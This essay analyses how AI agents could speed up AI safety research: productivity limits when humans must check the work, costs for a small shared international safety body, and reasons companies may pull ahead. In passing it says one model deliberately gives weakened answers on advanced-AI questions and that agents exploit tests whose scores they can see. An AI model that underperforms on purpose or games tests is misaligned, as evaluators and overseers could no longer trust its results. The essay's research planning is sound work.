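Suppose a safety project takes a researcher 100 hours, and AI can do 80 hours of that work without using any human time. The researcher still has to do the other 20, so they can finish five projects in the time one used to take. Making the AI faster doesn't raise this limit, because its share of the work already takes none of the researcher's time. In general, if AI does a fraction *a* of the work, one person can complete at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as many projects.

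Checking the AI's work lowers the limit:

| Share of the work AI does | Projects per researcher, no extra checking | With 10 extra hours of checking per project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 5 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 5 |
| 95% | 20 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.1 |

To match the tenfold increase in people that the METR researcher wished for, AI would have to do 90% of the work without adding any checking. With ten hours of checking per project, even 99% would not be enough. Wen and colleagues did find that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than inventing them would have, but they expect future ideas to be harder to verify.

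Kwa, a METR researcher, applied similar reasoning to programming at Anthropic. If researchers also have to do work that can't be sped up, faster coding can only increase their output up to a point. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. People can partly get around this limit by changing what they work on, for example by running ten low-effort experiments where they would once have thought hard about one.

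Projects can also differ from the average. A programme might have ten projects with clear scores, where AI does 95% of the work, and ten open-ended ones, where it does 20%. If each project used to take researchers 100 hours, the programme took 2,000 hours. It now takes 50 hours for the first ten and 800 for the rest, so the researchers finish only 2.4 times as fast and spend nearly all of their time on the open-ended work. That could be a very good use of their time, as Wen and colleagues hope, but a manager who wants a long list of results might choose more problems with clear scores.

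Finishing more projects is also different from making faster progress, since experiments need compute as well as people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that research labour would have to become about five times as fast to double the overall pace of AI progress. There seems to be no equivalent estimate for safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* includes, among the questions that need data, whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. If companies produce new models twice as fast, outside evaluators will need to double their output to keep up. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also do safety research, but says that no one can assume safety will keep pace.

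### What a small shared body could do

For some kinds of research, a shared body would now need far fewer people than Ho and colleagues imagined in 2023. The $10 million that would pay about 28 researchers at METR's rates could instead pay for about 550 experiments the size of the nine-agent one. If a person needed a week to set up each experiment and judge the results, about 12 people could handle all of them in a year. Designing a good test can take much longer than a week, but a dozen experienced people are much easier to recruit than several hundred.

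Such a body could start quickly. Wen's and Chen's teams both published their code, and their main experiments used small models that anyone can download. Anthropic says safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. The body could also publish the agents' failed ideas so that other groups don't repeat them.

The agents themselves seem to benefit from pooling their results. When Chen and colleagues stopped five agents from reading each other's results on flattery, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23% to 17%. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, so the result is only suggestive.

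### Why the companies could pull further ahead

The companies have better agents than outsiders do, and get them sooner. If time horizons grow tenfold a year, a model from six months ago can complete tasks only about a third as long as the newest one can. Outsiders may also get less out of the same model, since Claude Fable 5 gives deliberately weakened answers to questions about building advanced AI. Only Anthropic could have let Sonnet 5 train an unreleased version of Opus 4.8. A shared body with fewer permissions would have to test its methods on other models, and the half-point improvement on Sonnet 4 gives some reason to doubt that those methods would transfer.

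Compute could become a bigger problem as the research gets harder. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an agent has worked for days. Testing 160 methods for half an hour each takes 80 GPU-hours. If each test lasted three days, the same search would take 11,520 GPU-hours. EFAI's reported 100 million GPU-hours a year would be enough for more than 8,000 such searches. But if the model were so large that each test needed 1,000 GPUs, EFAI could run only eight searches a year.

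Automation will therefore probably help an international body, but help the companies more. A small body could do a lot of useful research on models it can download, but it would still need the companies' cooperation to study the newest ones. Its founders should worry less about hiring many people and more about getting compute, strong AI agents without the usual restrictions, and a few people whose judgement others trust. They would also have to pay those people to teach, because a body staffed only by senior researchers and AI agents would train nobody to replace them.

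The body could keep a set of tests secret from every company, run them on each new model, and replace them as they leaked. Secrecy matters because agents learn to exploit any test whose scores they can see, which is why Chen and colleagues kept a benchmark hidden. A company can't easily match this arrangement, because it decides when to look at its own hidden test and whether to publish the result. Writing the tests would be a good job for a dozen senior researchers from different countries, helped by native speakers of many languages.
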